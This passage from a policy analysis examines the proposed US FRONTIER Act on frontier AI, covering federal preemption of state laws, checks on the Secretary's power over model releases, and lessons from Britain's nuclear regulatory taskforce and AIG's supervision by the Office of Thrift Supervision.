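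King argues that contradictory state rules could force a company to build separate products or leave some states. That has not happened with the three existing frontier laws, which are nearly identical. The case for preemption therefore depends mostly on laws that states have not yet passed. It would become much stronger if several states required different safeguards, but section 9 is least clear on that subject.

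Opponents worry about losing rules that states can enforce now. The sponsors' first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision. The conservative Republican Chip Roy also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter".

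The sponsors then narrowed the clause to the three areas in section 9, which changed some minds. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had advised Congress not to pass the June draft but said a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Bullock later called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, also welcomed the narrower preemption and the audit provisions. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the new clause lasts until Congress repeals it.

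As written, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state laws in several respects. A developer would have to report stolen model weights within 72 hours of reasonably believing the theft had occurred, even if nobody had been hurt. None of the three states requires that. Verifiers would also judge whether a framework was adequate, which no state auditor has to do. The bill is weaker on false statements. It bans knowing inaccuracies in a model's transparency report, whereas California's ban also covers a developer's other statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with its framework.

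CSIS makes a different case for state laws, arguing that states can test rules that Congress might later adopt. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this view. Its 72-hour deadline and registration statement resemble New York's, and its compliance audit resembles Illinois's. If Congress had displaced state laws in 2025, the Act's drafters would have had fewer examples to copy. But the Illinois audit has not started yet, so the drafters borrowed its wording without evidence of how well the audit works.

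Preemption may not pass. The administration failed to get it into two pieces of legislation in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The federal government is also challenging state laws one at a time. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes how xAI sued in April to stop Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked the law three days after that. Because Colorado retreated so quickly, the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat SB 53. But it shows that a state law can be blocked without Congress replacing it.

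### One executive in control of releases

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but argues that no president should have sole control over releases. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival company in which the president's family had invested. It wants any such power to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

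The FRONTIER Act meets these demands in part. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of every order and publish each final order, with redactions. Provisional orders would not have to be published. The bill gives Congress no special power to cancel an order, so it would have to pass a law to do so, which the president could veto.

These checks apply when the Secretary acts, so they do little if the Secretary wrongly leaves a dangerous model alone, perhaps to help a favoured company. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but could not make the Secretary act. No other federal body could step in on that ground. A state might still ask a court to stop the model under its nuisance law, which is a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's treatment of states to Anthropic's.

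### Britain's nuclear taskforce

Britain has recently considered a single decision-maker for nuclear projects, which need approval from several regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation covers safety, environmental regulators cover discharges and waste, and planning authorities cover the site. Some defence sites also involve a separate military regulator.

In 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that this system was too complex and too slow. Its final report in November proposed creating a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to take final decisions across the different bodies, and merging the civil and military safety regulators. The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days and promised a plan to carry them out.

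The reform is too recent to show whether one decision-maker saves time without weakening safety. Environmental groups objected to the taskforce's proposals on nature protection. Their concern applies to any merger of regulators with different purposes, because officials in a single body may trade away an objective that a separate agency would defend. For example, a single AI authority responsible for both security and privacy might accept more monitoring of users' conversations than a data protection authority would.

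The taskforce was also trying to simplify approvals that British law already required. No US agency has a statutory duty to approve frontier models, so Congress could still choose which body makes the final decision before it creates several approval requirements.

### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurance group AIG had one supervisor for the whole company, the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS mainly supervised savings banks and became responsible for the group because AIG owned a small one. EU law required foreign financial groups to have group-wide supervision equivalent to the EU's own, and European authorities accepted the OTS's supervision as equivalent.

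AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts under which AIG would pay if certain debts went bad. By 2007 it had promised to cover almost $80 billion of securities, many backed by risky mortgages. As these lost value, AIG had to hand over more and more collateral. In September 2008 it ran short of cash, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion.

An OTS regional director told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency's power over the group existed to protect the savings bank, not to control risks at a subsidiary like Financial Products. John Reich, who had headed the OTS, said that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the swaps. His successor told Congress in 2009 that the agency should have taken a different approach to the swaps years earlier.

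The OTS therefore had authority over the whole group but paid too little attention to the part that brought it down. European authorities had accepted the OTS as an equivalent supervisor, so they had less reason to examine the group themselves, and this extended the effect of the OTS's mistake.

More supervisors might not have saved AIG. The group also lost roughly $20 billion by lending out its life insurers' securities and investing the cash it received in return. State insurance regulators supervised the insurers and did not prevent those losses either.

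AIG's experience under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished in 2010, suggests that Congress should give a single AI supervisor enough money to do its own examinations of the most dangerous parts of a company. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. The FRONTIER Act contains no such funding. Its registration fees would pay only for running the register, and the Under Secretary would depend heavily on verifiers that the developers choose and hire.
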